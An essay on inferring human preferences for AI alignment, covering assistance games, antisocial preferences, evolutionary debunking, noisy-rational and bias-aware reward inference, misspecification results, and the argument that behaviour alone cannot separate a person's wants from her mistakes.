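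No single explanation will fit everyone, and one person may be weak about food and hypocritical about charity. The low correlations among professors are compatible with both explanations, and with views that were never firm. Designers still have to assume something, for example when software must choose between a user's impulse and her considered judgement. If Anna is weak-willed, a machine that learns only from her food orders will help her go on failing. A machine that trusts what she says will impose a diet she never wanted if she is a hypocrite. A machine that correctly inferred the aims of Batson's coin flippers would help them cheat if it served those aims.

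### When the machine takes on a person's goals

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a formal version of such a machine in 2016. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. She knows her reward function, but the machine has only a probability for each possible one. Both choose policies that maximize the expected total reward. Since the machine scores well only by giving her what she wants, it has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept correction.

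Now suppose that the person is Bob, who lives next door to Alice. The machine thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he simply wants a pleasant garden, and a 50 per cent chance that he wants Alice's garden to look worse than his. One Saturday, he parks his van where it shades her roses. If a man who likes gardens would do this 10 per cent of the time and an envious one 70 per cent, the probability that Bob is envious becomes

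(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875.

The machine now has good reason to help shade the roses. It might ask Bob first, but he would say yes. The set-up is designed to keep the machine from misunderstanding Bob, so it doesn't protect Alice when he is cruel or envious and the machine understands him perfectly.

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell accepts that a machine loyal to one person would be willing to harm everyone else, and argues that it must consider other people's preferences too. He describes how much one person cares about another with a simple formula. If w stands for a person's own well-being, Bob's overall satisfaction is

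w(Bob) + c × w(Alice),

where c is positive if he wishes Alice well and negative if he wishes her harm. Say that both have a well-being of 10, that shading the roses would reduce hers to 6, and that c is −0.5. Bob's satisfaction would rise from 5 to 7. If Alice has no feelings about Bob either way, her satisfaction would fall from 10 to 6, so a machine that adds the two together leaves the roses alone. But if three neighbours all feel as Bob does, they gain 6 points between them and Alice loses 4. Counting everyone's preferences therefore doesn't protect a person whom enough people dislike.

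### Leaving out cruelty and envy

The economist John Harsanyi proposed a remedy in 1977. He defended a form of utilitarianism in which the right action is the one that best satisfies people's preferences, but he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards Bob can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Alice. Bob's other preferences still count as much as anyone else's. In the formula, any negative c becomes 0. Shading the roses then gives the neighbours nothing, however many of them want it, and takes 4 points from Alice.

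Russell has some sympathy for Harsanyi's proposal in the case of sadism, but points out that pride and envy have the same mathematical form. They are also far more common. A runner who trains for years to win a race wants the others to lose, and much of the appeal of a prestigious address or a job title is being ahead of somebody. A machine that ignored every such preference would ignore much of ordinary ambition.

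The rule that cruelty doesn't count also faces an objection in principle, because it is a moral judgement that the machine can't learn from Bob, who doesn't share it. The machine might learn it from other people, since most would presumably agree to it, but a majority could also vote to count cruelty, as Bob's street might. Harsanyi can answer that he based his theory on goodwill from the start, rather than deriving it from observations of people. That is a fair answer for a moral philosopher, but a designer who adopts it gives up the idea that the machine takes all its values from human preferences.

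Even with the rule in place, someone has to decide which preferences are antisocial. An employee might want her manager's bonus cut because she envies him or because she thinks it unfair to the rest of the staff, and her vote would be the same in either case. A crime victim may want the offender punished out of malice or out of a desire for justice. A designer would have to judge both the person's motive and whether that motive deserves weight. The second judgement seems unavoidable, and it is better to make it openly than to treat all preferences as equally good, which is also a moral judgement.

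### What if evolution gave us the wrong values?

A designer who makes such judgements relies on moral beliefs, and Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, examine the argument that natural selection shaped these beliefs without regard to whether they were true. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Similarly, if people came to believe they should favour their own group because doing so helped their ancestors survive, how obvious the belief feels is poor evidence that it is right.

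Some philosophers apply the argument to a particular moral belief, such as the belief that animals matter less than humans. Others apply it to all moral beliefs, which would leave a designer with no idea what values to give a machine. Telling the machine to follow "the true moral theory" would not help, because choosing that instruction is also a moral judgement.

Dale and Saad think designers have to deal with the argument because it could reasonably lower our confidence in our values and because a capable machine might come across it and change its own. They do not claim that the argument is sound. They consider it safer for a machine to change its values too little than too much, provided that people can correct it later. They tentatively suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which can act only when most or all members agree. An argument that misled one member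 might then fail to persuade the others. They admit this is unsuitable where doing nothing is dangerous, as when driving on a motorway.

Some philosophers reply that moral truths depend on human attitudes, much as rules of etiquette do, so evolution could not have led us away from them. Dale and Saad answer that some beliefs could be challenged even then, because a person's attitudes might change if she learned where they came from.

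Vavova seems to give a better reply in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*. To show that evolution probably misled us about morality, a critic needs some idea of what is right, just as we need to know something about trees to tell whether the pill misled us. We can't show that our moral beliefs are likely to be wrong without relying on some of them, and if we may rely on some, we can use those to correct the rest. Either way, we have no reason to give up on moral knowledge altogether.

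The reply does not refute the narrower arguments. A designer could use one of them against envy because envy helped our ancestors compete for food and mates, but the same argument would count against parents' love for their children, which helped our ancestors reproduce. Dale and Saad similarly argue that a machine that learns to discard human prejudice against other species because that prejudice has tribal origins might also discard the belief that friends and family matter. That belief has similar origins, but they think it may well be justified.

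## What does a machine learn if it assumes that people choose rationally?

A machine has to work out a person's preferences before its designer can decide which of them deserve weight. Most systems that infer preferences from behaviour assume that people choose rationally apart from random slips. As a result, they can mistake a bias for a preference, as the heating controller did. The harm depends on the kind of bias and on how much information the machine has about it.

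### The noisy-rational model

In the noisy-rational model, the chance that someone chooses an action is proportional to

exp(k × value of the action),

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The constant k is her sensitivity to value. If k is 0, she ignores value and picks at random. The larger k is, the more reliably she picks the best option. With two options, only the difference in value matters, and the odds that she chooses A over B are

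P(A) / P(B) = exp(k × (value of A − value of B)).

The examples below use k = 6.93 because each extra 0.1 of value then doubles the odds.

| A is worth more than B by | Odds of choosing A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

So people in this model make mistakes less often when more is at stake. A learner uses the formula in reverse. If it sees someone choose A over B 80 per cent of the time, it infers that A is worth 0.2 more to her than B.

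*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls this the most popular model of random choice in reward inference. Engineers use a version of it to train language models on human ratings. The model handles noise well but has trouble with bias.

### A doughnut now or health later

Suppose a woman values a doughnut at 1 and the benefit to her health of skipping it at 2. She enjoys the doughnut at once, but the health benefit comes later, and she counts anything later at only 0.4 of its value. She has the same present bias as the clerk who put off his paperwork, but hers is stronger.

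When she chooses today, the doughnut counts as 1 and health as 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. The doughnut is ahead by 0.2, so she takes it 80 per cent of the time. When she chooses a week ahead, both are in the future, so the doughnut counts as 0.4 and health still as 0.8. Health is ahead by 0.4, so she picks the doughnut only about 6 per cent of the time.

A learner that ignores the bias and is given only today's choices will infer that the doughnut is worth 0.2 more to her than health, when health is actually worth 1 more.

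More data of the same kind makes the learner more confident in its mistake. Suppose it starts undecided between two possibilities: the doughnut is worth 0.2 more to her, or health is. She would take the doughnut 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. Each doughnut she takes therefore quadruples the odds that she prefers doughnuts, and each one she refuses divides them by 4. If she takes four out of five, the odds are 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64 to 1. If she takes eight out of ten, they are 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096 to 1. The learner would rate the truth, that she values health at 1 more, as even less likely, because an unbiased person with those values would take the doughnut only about once in 1,000 times. A machine that then ordered her shopping a week ahead would choose doughnuts, which she would turn down 16 times out of 17 if it asked her.

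Showing this learner both kinds of choice does not solve the problem, because its conclusion then depends on how many of each it sees. If it sees equal numbers, she takes the doughnut 43 per cent of the time, and it infers that health is worth 0.04 more. If it sees four immediate choices for every one made in advance, she takes the doughnut 65 per cent of the time, and it infers that the doughnut is worth 0.09 more.

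A learner that knows she counts later things at 0.4 can recover both values. Let D be the value of the doughnut and H the value of health. The two rates give

D − 0.4H = ln(4) / 6.93 = 0.2 (today)

0.4D − 0.4H = −ln(16) / 6.93 = −0.4 (a week ahead).

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 0.6D = 0.6, so D = 1. Putting that into the first equation gives 0.4H = 0.8, so H = 2.

### Inferring the bias as well

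Machines rarely know a person's bias in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an early attempt to infer a person's bias and preferences together. It simulated people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch at a vegetarian café, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a doughnut shop. Each meal had an immediate value and a delayed one, so the model could represent food that is more tempting when a person is near it.

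The simulated walkers could discount the future hyperbolically, which means that the weight of an outcome falls steeply over the first few days of delay and slowly after that. In the simplest version, an outcome d days away has a weight of 1/(1 + d). Like the clerk, someone who discounts this way can abandon a plan when the time comes. For example, she prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, but on the thirtieth day she takes the 100.

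People who discount like this don't always foresee that they will give in to temptation. A naive walker sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. A sophisticated walker knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues had their program consider many possible walkers, each with a different combination of tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise. It calculated how likely each one was to take the observed route and gave more weight to the likelier ones. When a walker headed for the café and ended up at the doughnut shop, the program inferred that she was either very erratic or naive. If she was naive, she must have valued the café more than the doughnut shop, since she set off for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts.

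The program found another explanation for the longer route. If the noodle shop was closed, she might have headed there without knowing that it was closed, then settled for the café. Her detour would then come from a false belief, like that of the resident who misunderstood her thermostat, and not from temptation.

The program could also infer that someone preferred the option she chose less often. Given a walker who chose doughnuts twice and once took the longer route to the café, it assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise.

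To check whether these inferences were sensible, the researchers asked people to judge the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information rated temptation as the best explanation. In another, 31 people wrote explanations for the naive route and 40 for the sophisticated one. People and the program agreed on the three most likely explanations for each route, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency. In the last experiment, 50 people judged the three lunches, and 54 per cent thought that the walker preferred the café.

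That final figure is weak support, because its margin of error of 7 percentage points includes an even split. Agreement with human judges shows that the program's inferences about others are much like people's, but both could be wrong. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard for future work.

The program also can't always distinguish a bias from a preference. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, reports Evans's example of someone who has promised to clean the house but accepts a last-minute invitation to a party. She might be giving in to temptation, or she might value living for the moment. Evans considered it difficult or even impossible in general to separate the two, and in the same year Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a version of this claim for learners that rely on behaviour alone.

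Singh and colleagues (2018) developed methods that allow for another bias, sensitivity to risk. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn people's biases from data instead of specifying them, but *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that they met significant practical difficulties. A designer who wants a machine to allow for a bias will therefore usually have to tell it something about that bias first.

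### When watching is worse than guessing

Chan and colleagues studied what happens when the designer is wrong about the bias. They used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check a machine's answer. Asking people what they want would not be an independent check, since their reports may also be biased.

The researchers started from the standard equation for planning, in which a person chooses the action with the highest total of immediate and expected future reward. They changed one part of the equation at a time to produce eight kinds of imperfect person. One made random errors, as in the noisy-rational model. Others overestimated their control over chance events, were too optimistic or pessimistic, or felt losses more strongly than gains. One cared only about the best moment of an experience, and three were shortsighted in different ways.

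In the simplest tests, each simulated person moved around a random world with 10 locations, and the learner had to work out which of 64 reward functions the person had. The researchers scored the learner by how much probability it gave to the right function. A learner that wrongly assumed the person's mistakes were just random noise did much worse than one with the correct model. In some cases, it would have done better to keep its initial guess than to learn from watching the person.

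The doughnut example shows how this can happen. Before it saw any choices, the learner gave equal odds to the woman preferring health and preferring doughnuts. After ten choices, it favored the wrong answer by 4,096 to 1, which made it harder to correct than it had been at the start.

An approximate correction can still help. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong amount often did much better than one that assumed noise. So did a learner that assumed a different kind of shortsightedness from the person's. Suppose our learner assumes that the woman counts later things at 0.8 instead of 0.4. The same two rates then give D = 3 and H = 3.5. If it assumes 0.2, they give D = 0.75 and H = 2.75. The amounts are wrong in both cases, but the learner correctly finds that health is worth more to her.

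It can do this only because its data include choices made a week ahead as well as today's. A learner with only today's choices could infer that D − 0.4H = 0.2, which fits D = 1 and H = 2 but also D = 0.28 and H = 0.2. Even with the correct model of her bias, it could not determine which she valued more.

### Why a bias can reveal more than perfect rationality

Chan and colleagues found that a learner with the correct model and enough data could learn more from seven of their eight kinds of imperfect person than from a perfectly rational one, at least for some strength of the bias. The exception was the person who felt losses more strongly than gains. The researchers had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

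A machine can learn about people's values from their behaviour if people with different values behave differently, but rational people with different values often do the same thing. In a driving simulation, a learner had to infer which of four possible reward functions a driver had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whether or not he cared about speed. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead also merged if he didn't much care about speed, but if he did, he tried to overtake by going off the road.

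| Steps the driver planned ahead | Information gained | Learner's remaining uncertainty, in equally likely reward functions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | About 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.562 | About 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.004 | About 4.0 |

Watching the shortsighted driver roughly halved the possibilities, while watching the most farsighted one taught the learner almost nothing. In another test, a walker had to pass a hole in the ice to reach a reward. A rational walker kept away from the hole whichever reward was larger, but an optimistic one took the risk and so showed which reward she wanted.

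Random errors can be informative for a similar reason, since how often a person makes them shows how strong her preference is. A perfectly rational person who prefers tea to coffee always chooses tea, whether she prefers it slightly or strongly. A noisy-rational person with k = 6.93 chooses tea 67 per cent of the time if tea is worth 0.1 more to her than coffee, and 80 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.2 more.

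Chan and colleagues express this with mutual information, which measures how much seeing someone's behaviour reduces uncertainty about her reward function:

information = uncertainty before − uncertainty after.

In some simple worlds, perfectly rational behaviour provably gives no information about the reward function, while noisy-rational behaviour identifies it completely. The proof assumes that the learner has the exact probability of each choice, which in practice would take very many observations.

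The doughnut example has the same property. If the woman had no present bias, she would nearly always choose health, on either day. However long the learner watched, it could infer only that health is worth 1 more than the doughnut, which fits values of 1 and 2 just as well as 10 and 11. Because her bias makes her weigh the two differently today and a week ahead, the learner can work out each value separately.

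Chan and colleagues even suggest training people to act shortsightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. That might help with a robot arm, but it is hard to imagine anyone living that way to teach a machine their values. The more practical conclusion is that designers lose information if they treat a bias as noise. To use that information, they need a good model of the bias. The researchers had one in these experiments because they had written it themselves.

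### How accurate does the model have to be?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of a human being, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging result is that when actions vary continuously, like the setting of a dimmer switch, a model can match a person's behaviour arbitrarily closely and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible. The example is, in effect, someone who likes dim light but has an odd fixation on one exact setting near the top. The setting is so narrow that the fixation hardly changes her behaviour overall. But if the only choice on record is that setting, the learner will conclude that she likes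 bright light.

Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely, because the bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the learner happened to record. Under a further condition, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between the model and the person.

The difference between the model and the person is measured by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each action with the person's actual probabilities. Halving this difference also halves the upper limit on the squared error. The number c describes how sharply the person's choices point to one reward function. If c is close to 0, many reward functions fit the choices almost equally well, and the limit is too high to be useful.

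Roughly, the condition is that as a reward increases, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. This can fail even in a grid of nine squares, where moving up may be the best choice when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between. The condition still sounds reasonable, since raising the value of chocolate should not make anyone switch from chocolate to vanilla.

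The researchers then tested simulated people who were shortsighted or had false beliefs about the world, and found no case where a small error in the model of the person led to a large error in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer where each player was trying to land. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-perfect play would infer the wrong landing spot. As the researchers made the learner's model more like the real players, its error fell steadily.

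This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the model by mixing in more and more of the players' own recorded behaviour, so every change brought it closer to how the players actually behaved. A designer who doesn't already know how people behave can fix one mistake in a model while introducing another. Inferring the position of a landing pad is also much simpler than inferring what someone values.

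Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues, partly because they measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues compare the numbers that define two reward functions, which can be misleading. Values of 1 for a doughnut and 2 for health describe the same preferences as 10 and 20, even though the numbers are far apart. Values of 0.01 and 0.02 are close to 0.02 and 0.01, but they describe opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate instead compare how two reward functions rank every possible way of behaving. Their measure ranges from 0, for identical rankings, to 1.

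By this measure, neither the noisy-rational model nor any other model in a very broad class can guarantee a small error, even if the person's behaviour differs only slightly from the model. For example, someone who values A at 0.001 more than B chooses A 50.2 per cent of the time, and someone who values A at 0.001 less chooses it 49.8 per cent of the time. A very small error in the model can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The reversal would do little harm in this example, because the person hardly cares which option they get, but the measure does not account for how strong their preferences are overall.

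Their result about discounting is more troubling. They prove that a learner that is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which they consider very large. Suppose a man gets 890 units of pleasure from an evening out and 1,000 units of misery the next day, and gives tomorrow a weight of 0.89. The two cancel, so he goes out half the time, just like someone who feels nothing either way. A learner that assumes a weight of 0.90 calculates 890 − 900 = −10 and expects him to stay at home. When he goes out anyway, it has to reject his true reward function and settle on a false one. If we multiply both amounts by ten, he behaves as before, but the learner's miscalculation grows to 100.

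Hong and colleagues assume that rewards have a maximum size, which rules out unlimited growth. The limit they derive for shortsighted people includes this maximum as a factor. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their results, but it is difficult to do this without excluding the true reward function.

They prove a similar result for errors about how the person's actions affect the world. The learner can also be wrong about which options she had. If the canteen had run out of fruit, a learner that thought fruit was available would take her choice of a doughnut as evidence that she preferred doughnuts to fruit. Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in 2020 that such mistakes are sometimes catastrophic.

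An error about k, by contrast, would not stop the learner from ranking the woman's options correctly. If it assumed that k was 13.86 instead of 6.93, it would infer a value of 0.5 for the doughnut instead of 1, and 1 for health instead of 2. It would conclude that she cared half as much as she does and was twice as careful.

Skalse and Abate show what can go wrong in the worst case, and Hong and colleagues show that it need not go wrong in ordinary cases, so the two sets of results are compatible. I find Hong and colleagues' results more useful for a film recommender, where an occasional bad guess does little damage. The lack of a guarantee matters more for a machine that controls something important, since its designers may not discover that theirs was a bad case until the machine has acted. Skalse and Abate recommend checking inferred rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other evidence,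 and building machines that allow for their reward function being wrong.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

In all these models, a person's way of choosing is fixed. But someone new to films may try several genres before finding out that she likes thrillers, so her early choices are weak evidence of her taste. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from seeing what such a person chooses but not how much she enjoys it.

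They first assume only that she improves, meaning that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the total enjoyment she has missed by not choosing the best option every time. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by predicting that her latest choice is her favourite. If enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most 1 more than the limit on her own regret.

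But the observer can't learn how much she values anything else. Suppose she watches a thriller every night. She may love thrillers and get nothing from other films, or she may like all films equally. She behaves identically and has no regret in either case, so any estimate of how much she values other films must be badly wrong in at least one case, no matter how many nights the observer watches her.

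They get a better result by assuming that her estimates of each option's value approach the truth and that she chooses according to the noisy-rational formula, using her current estimates. The observer can then treat her past choices as if she had always known her own taste, because her early mistakes become a shrinking share of the record. Suppose thrillers are worth 0.2 more to her than comedies and k is 6.93. She chooses at random for the first 20 films and then picks thrillers 80 per cent of the time.

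| Films watched | Thrillers | Inferred extra value of thrillers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 74 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 794 | 0.19 |

The observer must know k to get the amounts right, and must wait until she has tried every option at least once. The guarantee is also weaker if she chooses some options very rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that an observer could predict her choice probabilities without this weakness. As in the tea and coffee example, the observer can learn more than which option is her favourite because she keeps making mistakes.

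Both sets of guarantees require the woman with the doughnut to improve with experience, but not all biases fade with practice. If health really is worth 2 to her and she keeps her present bias, she will still take the doughnut 80 per cent of the time after a thousand choices. Her average regret will never approach zero, and an observer that assumes her latest choice is her favourite will usually be wrong. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave the study of people with such lasting limitations to future work.

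## Can behaviour alone show what an inconsistent person wants?

A machine with the wrong model of a person's biases will misjudge what she wants, and its designer rarely has the right model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without assumptions about her biases, a machine can't work out both what she wants and where she goes wrong, even from a complete record of what she does.

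### One behaviour, two unknowns

They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour. Her skill, her mistakes and her biases all belong to the planner. Together they produce her policy, a full description of what she would do in every situation:

planner(reward function) = policy.

A machine can observe only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case, in which the machine already knows her policy perfectly. Even then, it has one equation with two unknowns. Someone who knows only that two numbers multiply to 12 can't tell whether they are 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or −3 and −4.

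Suppose Anna always picks tea when somebody offers her tea or coffee. At least three accounts of her fit.

| How she chooses | Value of tea to her | Value of coffee to her | What a helpful machine would bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the drink she values more | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| She takes the drink she values less | 0 | 1 | Coffee |
| She takes tea whatever she values | 0 | 0 | Either |

Nothing Anna does counts against the idea that she loves coffee and always chooses wrongly, absurd as that sounds. Asking her doesn't help, because her answers are part of her behaviour too. If she gets everything backwards, she will also give the wrong answer when asked which drink she likes.

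Any reward function can fit any policy, meaning any pattern of behaviour. To prove this, let the planner, which turns rewards into behaviour, ignore the reward function and output the policy regardless. A machine could therefore conclude that Anna wants most to collect stamps, and that her wants have no effect on what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

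Researchers already knew that behaviour does not fully determine a person's reward function, even when the person chooses well. The scale of the reward is arbitrary. Less obviously, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, a learner can assign the reward to the step that leads to a destination instead of to the destination itself. Suppose a hotel guest presses 9 in the lift every evening and arrives at the roof garden. She may like the garden or she may like pressing 9, and we could find out which by rewiring the lift so that 9 leads to the basement. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which treats the same problem in economics, suggests that such experiments in changed environments may help.

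But rewiring the lift won't settle the doubt about Anna's drinks. If the guest finds the new button for the garden and goes up as before, she may love the garden, or she may hate it and consistently choose what she doesn't want. Changing her surroundings can help us tell two possible rewards apart only if we already know something about how she pursues them.

### How badly could the machine do?

Suppose the machine has to choose Anna's drink. One drink is worth 1 to her and the other −1, and it doesn't know which is which. If it brings tea with probability q, its expected regret, meaning the value she misses, is

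2 × (1 − q) if she prefers tea

2 × q if she prefers coffee.

These add up to 2 whatever q is, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The worst possible regret is 2, which happens when the machine always brings the drink she dislikes. The machine therefore can't guarantee a regret below 1, half the worst case, and it can guarantee 1 only by tossing a coin.

Tom Everitt and colleagues proved the general version in 2017 for machines that receive a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever such a machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this to machines that observe a person who may choose badly. One reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted their paper, thought this step had not taken much work and that the important contribution was the argument about simplicity.

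### Why the simplest account does not help

Learners face a similar difficulty in most subjects. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue in any way, but nearly everyone expects 10 because we prefer simple explanations. This preference is called Occam's razor, and we might expect it to rule out the explanation that a woman gets everything backwards.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. The length depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the correct account of Anna is the single character "0". They therefore assume a reasonable language, in which a handful of basic operations are short to write. They then construct three accounts that fit any policy and that nobody would accept:

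- She wants nothing, and her planner is a list of what she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for whatever her policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
- She is perfectly irrational. Her reward is −1 for whatever her policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, and she always picks the lowest number.

Programs for the three accounts above are never much longer than the shortest program that produces any planner and reward function that fit Anna. Adding one line to that shortest program, to apply the planner to the reward function, turns it into a program for her policy. A few more lines turn her policy into any of the three accounts. If the shortest program is 1,000,000 characters long and the added lines take 200, each account needs at most 1,000,200 characters.

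Each would also be a poor guide to helping anyone. The second implies that the woman with the doughnut has no bias, so a machine that served her would keep giving her doughnuts.

If a planner and reward function fit a person's behaviour, we can replace every reward with its negative and have the planner aim for whatever it used to avoid. The behaviour stays the same because the two reversals cancel out, just as −3 × −4 equals 3 × 4. The reversed account is also about as simple as the original, since a program that looks for the smallest number is about as long as one that looks for the largest. So even if a machine found the right account of Anna, it would have hardly any reason, on grounds of simplicity, to prefer that account to one in which she hates everything she loves.

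Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the planner that just follows the policy, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Some have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That would exclude all three accounts in the list, but a combination of them could still meet the requirement, for example one that uses the first in some situations and the second in others.

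All of this holds given a reasonable language, but it doesn't settle how long the *sensible* account is, meaning the one most people would accept as a fair description of Anna's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is longer than the others, and describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. A sensible account has to state how strong each bias is in every situation, and explain why an arbitrary number seems to shift the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. What counts as sensible also depends on who is judging. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. People have also been thinking about rationality for thousands of years, and nobody has found a simple recipe for separating wants from mistakes.

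The NIPS reviewer called this a strong assumption that the submitted version did not justify, but found the explanation in the two researchers' reply convincing.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, objects that the same reasoning would undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour by a planner and a reward function, and the useless accounts are just as simple. In one, the universe begins empty, with a single law that the whole of history then happens. In another, the starting conditions list the whole of history and the laws do nothing. If such accounts made simplicity an unsafe guide to people's wants, they should also make it an unsafe guide to the laws of nature, and few philosophers of science would accept that.

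He also thinks that the arguments for the conjecture don't support it. An account can be very long and still be the shortest there is. If Anna behaves as she does because she has certain wants and pursues them imperfectly, then the shortest way to describe her policy may be to write down the wants and the imperfections and derive the policy from them. The sensible account would then be the one with 1,000,000 characters, and the useless ones would contain it plus a few extra lines. Showing that human biases are intricate, or that nobody has managed to describe them, doesn't count against this, since the laws of physics are also intricate and not yet fully described.

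Kokotajlo describes a donor who claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives where people can see it, and gives to charities that do little good. We could suppose that he does care, and add a separate excuse for each fact. Or we could suppose that he wants his friends, and himself, to believe that he cares. The second account fits the facts equally well, and many people would accept it because it is much shorter. Batson interpreted his coin flippers in a similar way.

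The example shows that people rely on simplicity when they judge motives, but they use it to choose between two accounts that both make the donor fairly good at getting what he wants. Nobody considers that he might want the poor to suffer and keep helping them by mistake, because something other than simplicity ruled that out before the comparison began.

Armstrong's main answer is that physicists have a different task, which is to predict what happens. The equivalent task with Anna is to predict what she will do, and he thinks simplicity can handle that. Splitting her policy into wants and mistakes is a further step, because a machine that could predict Anna perfectly would still have to decide what she wants, whereas physicists with unlimited data and intelligence would have nothing left to find out. Kokotajlo replies that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been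 different. If all of history were one law, changing the starting conditions would change nothing, so publishing the nuclear launch codes would have been perfectly safe.

Another commenter gave a better reason to treat the two cases differently. We see the same physical laws act on many different conditions, so a false split between laws and conditions soon leads to false predictions. With Anna we see only one policy, and nobody can give her a different reward function to see what her planner would do with it. A third commenter doubted that anything like a reward function in people's heads drives what they do. If nothing like that does, the shortest program for Anna's behaviour need not contain one.

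Armstrong concedes that there might be a simple way to derive Anna's biases from her policy, which would make the conjecture false, but he counts the failure to find one as evidence that none exists. Kokotajlo suspects that simplicity will not be enough. Better theories of the mind may divide a person into many parts rather than two, and people would then have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which it should correct.

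Kokotajlo seems to be right that the conjecture lacks good support, but the practical conclusion still holds, because the argument from the reversed account doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the sensible account is the shortest, the reversed one is about as short. If a machine chose between them by counting characters, whether it pursued what Anna wants or the opposite would depend on a detail of its programming language. Kokotajlo objects that we could add two cancelling reversals to any theory in any subject. That is true, but in physics both versions give the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which we use. It does matter for a machine that serves Anna, because the machine acts on the reward function alone, without the planner that cancels the reversal.

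### Would it help to look inside?

A machine might learn more if it could examine Anna's mind as well as her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were even stronger. Alice calls, and two opposite motives could explain it. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence.

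If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to find out what she wants. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50 per cent. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 50 per cent. But this method works only if the variable called "chance of winning" really stands for her chance of winning, and a brain has no labelled variables.

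Even complete knowledge of how an agent works can leave open what it wants. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an earlier and less formal version of the argument, Armstrong imagines an agent whose entire program is to press one button until an observer flips a switch, and then press another. Flipping the switch might be like forcing brain surgery on the agent, freeing it from a tiresome social duty, or changing what gives it pleasure. The program doesn't settle which, and there is nothing else about the agent to examine.

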